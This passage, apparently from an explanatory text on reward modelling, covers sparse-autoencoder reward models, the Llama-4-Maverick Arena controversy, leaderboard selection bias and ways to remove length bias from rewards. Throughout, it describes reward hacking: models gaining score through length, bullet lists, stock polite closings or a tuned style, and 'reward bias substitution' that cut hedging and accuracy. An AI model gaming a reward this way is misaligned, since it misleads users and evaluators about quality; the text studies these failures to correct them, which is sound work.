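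Several details limit how far these results generalize. The GPT-3.5 version selected from at most 16 drafts, a milder test than the other versions had. The gold standard is also a neural network and may share biases, such as favoring longer outputs. Claude was told to rate helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, which are also among the features, so part of the compositional models' advantage may come from this overlap. On SHP, the difference in win rate between the two Flan-T5 models is well within the margin of error.

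The drafts came from a small model with 780 million parameters, and the published examples include one-word answers such as "Robots". Choosing more detailed drafts was an easy way to improve on those, but it might do little for a current chatbot, whose answers are already detailed. The researchers could see that selection favored detail, because the average detail score rose faster than the readability score as they selected from more drafts. A standard reward model would have shown only that the total was rising.

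### A linear score over features inside the network

Language-model questions and counting rules both require someone to list the features in advance. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, instead take the features from inside the language model. Their Sparse Autoencoder-Enhanced Reward Model (SARM) keeps only the lower half of Llama 3's layers and feeds their output to a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Movva and colleagues applied to response differences. The autoencoder converts this output into a long list of features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them.

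The version based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The researchers first train the autoencoder on ordinary web text, using the network's internal state at the end of each sentence so that the features describe whole passages rather than single words. They then freeze the autoencoder and train the weights, along with the layers below, on about 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork.

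This version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, higher than all 12 models it was compared with. Skywork's own reward model, which uses a full-size Llama, scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. Much of the lead over Skywork's model came from questions with several equally good answers (79.6 against 71.7), while SARM did slightly worse on factuality and safety. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered the score to 68.4. The linear final step therefore did not reduce accuracy on this test, and the autoencoder's features helped more than extra parameters alone.

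The meaning of the features is less certain. GPT-4o labels each one based on passages that activate it. One positively weighted feature is labelled "ethical considerations", and GPT-4o found no clear deviation from that theme. But one of the three published passages is a stock closing line, "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask". If the feature also responds to polite endings, a language model trained on this reward could increase its reward by adding one. Another feature, labelled as derogatory and offensive, responds to both a mild joke about three nationalities in a bar and advice on hiding from the authorities.

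Training the lower layers can also change what the autoencoder's features represent. The autoencoder learned its features from one version of those layers, and preference training then changes its inputs. A feature that once tracked ethics could come to carry any signal that helps predict the winner. Zhang and colleagues label the features after this training, which helps, but a good label should also predict which new passages will activate the feature. Movva and colleagues kept a label only if it passed such a test.

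The researchers tested whether they could adjust one preference without changing others. They picked the feature most associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose, while scores for other responses, including bad answers to the same questions, hardly changed. Changing the weight can only affect responses that activate the feature, so the experiment shows that this feature is fairly specific to safe answers. It doesn't show what a language model would learn to write if trained on the adjusted reward.

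### Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a high Arena rank for one of them, Maverick, but a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, had earned that rank. In a statement on 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta had not interpreted the platform's rules as expected and should have made it clearer that the experimental version was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of that version's comparisons and promised to test the released version.

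The statement does not say how Meta customised the model or which features of its answers won votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) noted that the published answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji, and inferred that Meta had tuned the model for the leaderboard. That is plausible, but comparing the style of the answers can't establish what reward, if any, Meta trained the model on.

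Measured style seems to explain only part of the difference between the two versions' ranks. The experimental model fell from second place to fifth when Arena controlled for length and formatting, and adjusting for tone and emoji as well lowered it further. The ordinary version of Maverick ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder. Ranks are a crude measure because small differences in score can separate many models, and the two versions may also have differed in ability. But if length and formatting had accounted for the whole advantage, controlling for them should have brought the experimental model much closer to the ordinary one. Customisation may have helped through qualities that the regression doesn't measure, such as humour or willingness to play along.

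Choosing among versions of a model is also a form of best-of-n selection, with votes as the reward. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on Arena before the Llama 4 release. If all 27 had been equally good, luck alone would have made the highest measured score about two standard errors too high on average. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that this bias vanishes quickly as a released model collects new votes. New votes do remove the effect of luck, but they can't remove an advantage that comes from fitting the voters' tastes, because the new voters share those tastes.

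Arena now requires a company that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ. Companies may still test several variants first.

### Taking length out of the reward

Removing length from a length-heavy reward can shift the problem to another feature, such as lists. In the example with four drafts, setting the length weight to zero leaves a reward of 0.20 per list item. The third draft now scores highest, and a fifth draft with its text split into 30 bullet points would score higher still. Refitting the reward without length could make this worse, since lists had a larger weight in LMSYS's analysis when the regression left out length.

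Neural reward models present a similar problem, and their length bias is harder to remove. The method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.53 to 0.468, the lowest of the methods compared, but length still accounts for about 22% of the variation in scores.

Another approach is to subtract a penalty for each token during training. Lamparth and colleagues did this with a small Llama model and four random seeds per setting. The penalty shortened responses, but it also made the model express more confidence and answer fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Neither problem appeared in training without the penalty.

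They call this reward bias substitution, meaning that a model that can no longer raise its score through one feature learns to raise it through another. The length penalty may also have discouraged hedging directly, since a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but" adds tokens. A developer who checked only length would have judged the experiment a success.

Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses would not have revealed the problem either. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response in it. The trained model will write responses that are not in the set, just as the votes did not cover the 900-word draft. They also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting reward models, and none came with enough evidence to rule out substitution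 or overcorrection.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) illustrates this gap between existing and new responses. It used the scores of a critic, a network that estimates how good an answer is, as a reward. The raw scores favoured short answers, so the researchers estimated how scores changed with length and subtracted none, some or all of that trend. With no correction, training shortened responses by 35%. With the full correction, which should have made the reward neutral to length, responses grew by 34% until they reached the length limit. The fully corrected version was also the most accurate for most of the run, so the extra length was not entirely wasted. The paper describes such a bias as harmless when the scores are only read, but unsafe when a model is trained to increase them.

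The most encouraging result comes from multiplying the reward instead of subtracting from it. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, had a language model write a group of answers to each prompt and scored them with

$$\hat{R} = R \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell / \bar{\ell}},$$

where $R$ is the original reward, $\ell$ is the answer's length, $\bar{\ell}$ is the group's average length, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1. A good answer with a reward of 1 gets 0.50 at average length and 0.67 at half that length. A useless answer with a reward of 0 gets 0 however short it is. With a subtracted penalty, the useless answer would gain from being shorter, and the model could learn to be brief instead of good. In the researchers' experiments, subtracted penalties shortened answers quickly but lowered the task reward at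 every strength they tried.

With the multiplied reward, RLHF raised the score of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B from 77.2 to 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic test that uses difficult prompts from Arena. Longer answers can't explain the improvement, because average length hardly changed, from 1,171 tokens to 1,178. Standard training increased it to 2,343. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment, by contrast, almost all of the gain in reward came with extra length.

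The method needs a meaningful zero, which preference pairs do not supply. Li and colleagues assume in their analysis that rewards lie between 0 and 1, but a Bradley-Terry reward model may well give a mediocre answer −1. Multiplying then raises the score as the answer gets longer instead of lowering it, from −0.50 at average length to −0.33 at twice that length. A developer must first rescale the scores so that the worst answers are near zero.

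A language model also judges Arena-Hard-Auto, so formatting or a confident tone could account for some of the 15.6 points. One check that would help test this, which Lamparth and colleagues recommend, is to apply the corrected reward to at least two different starting models, by training or best-of-n selection, and report how the new responses change in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.
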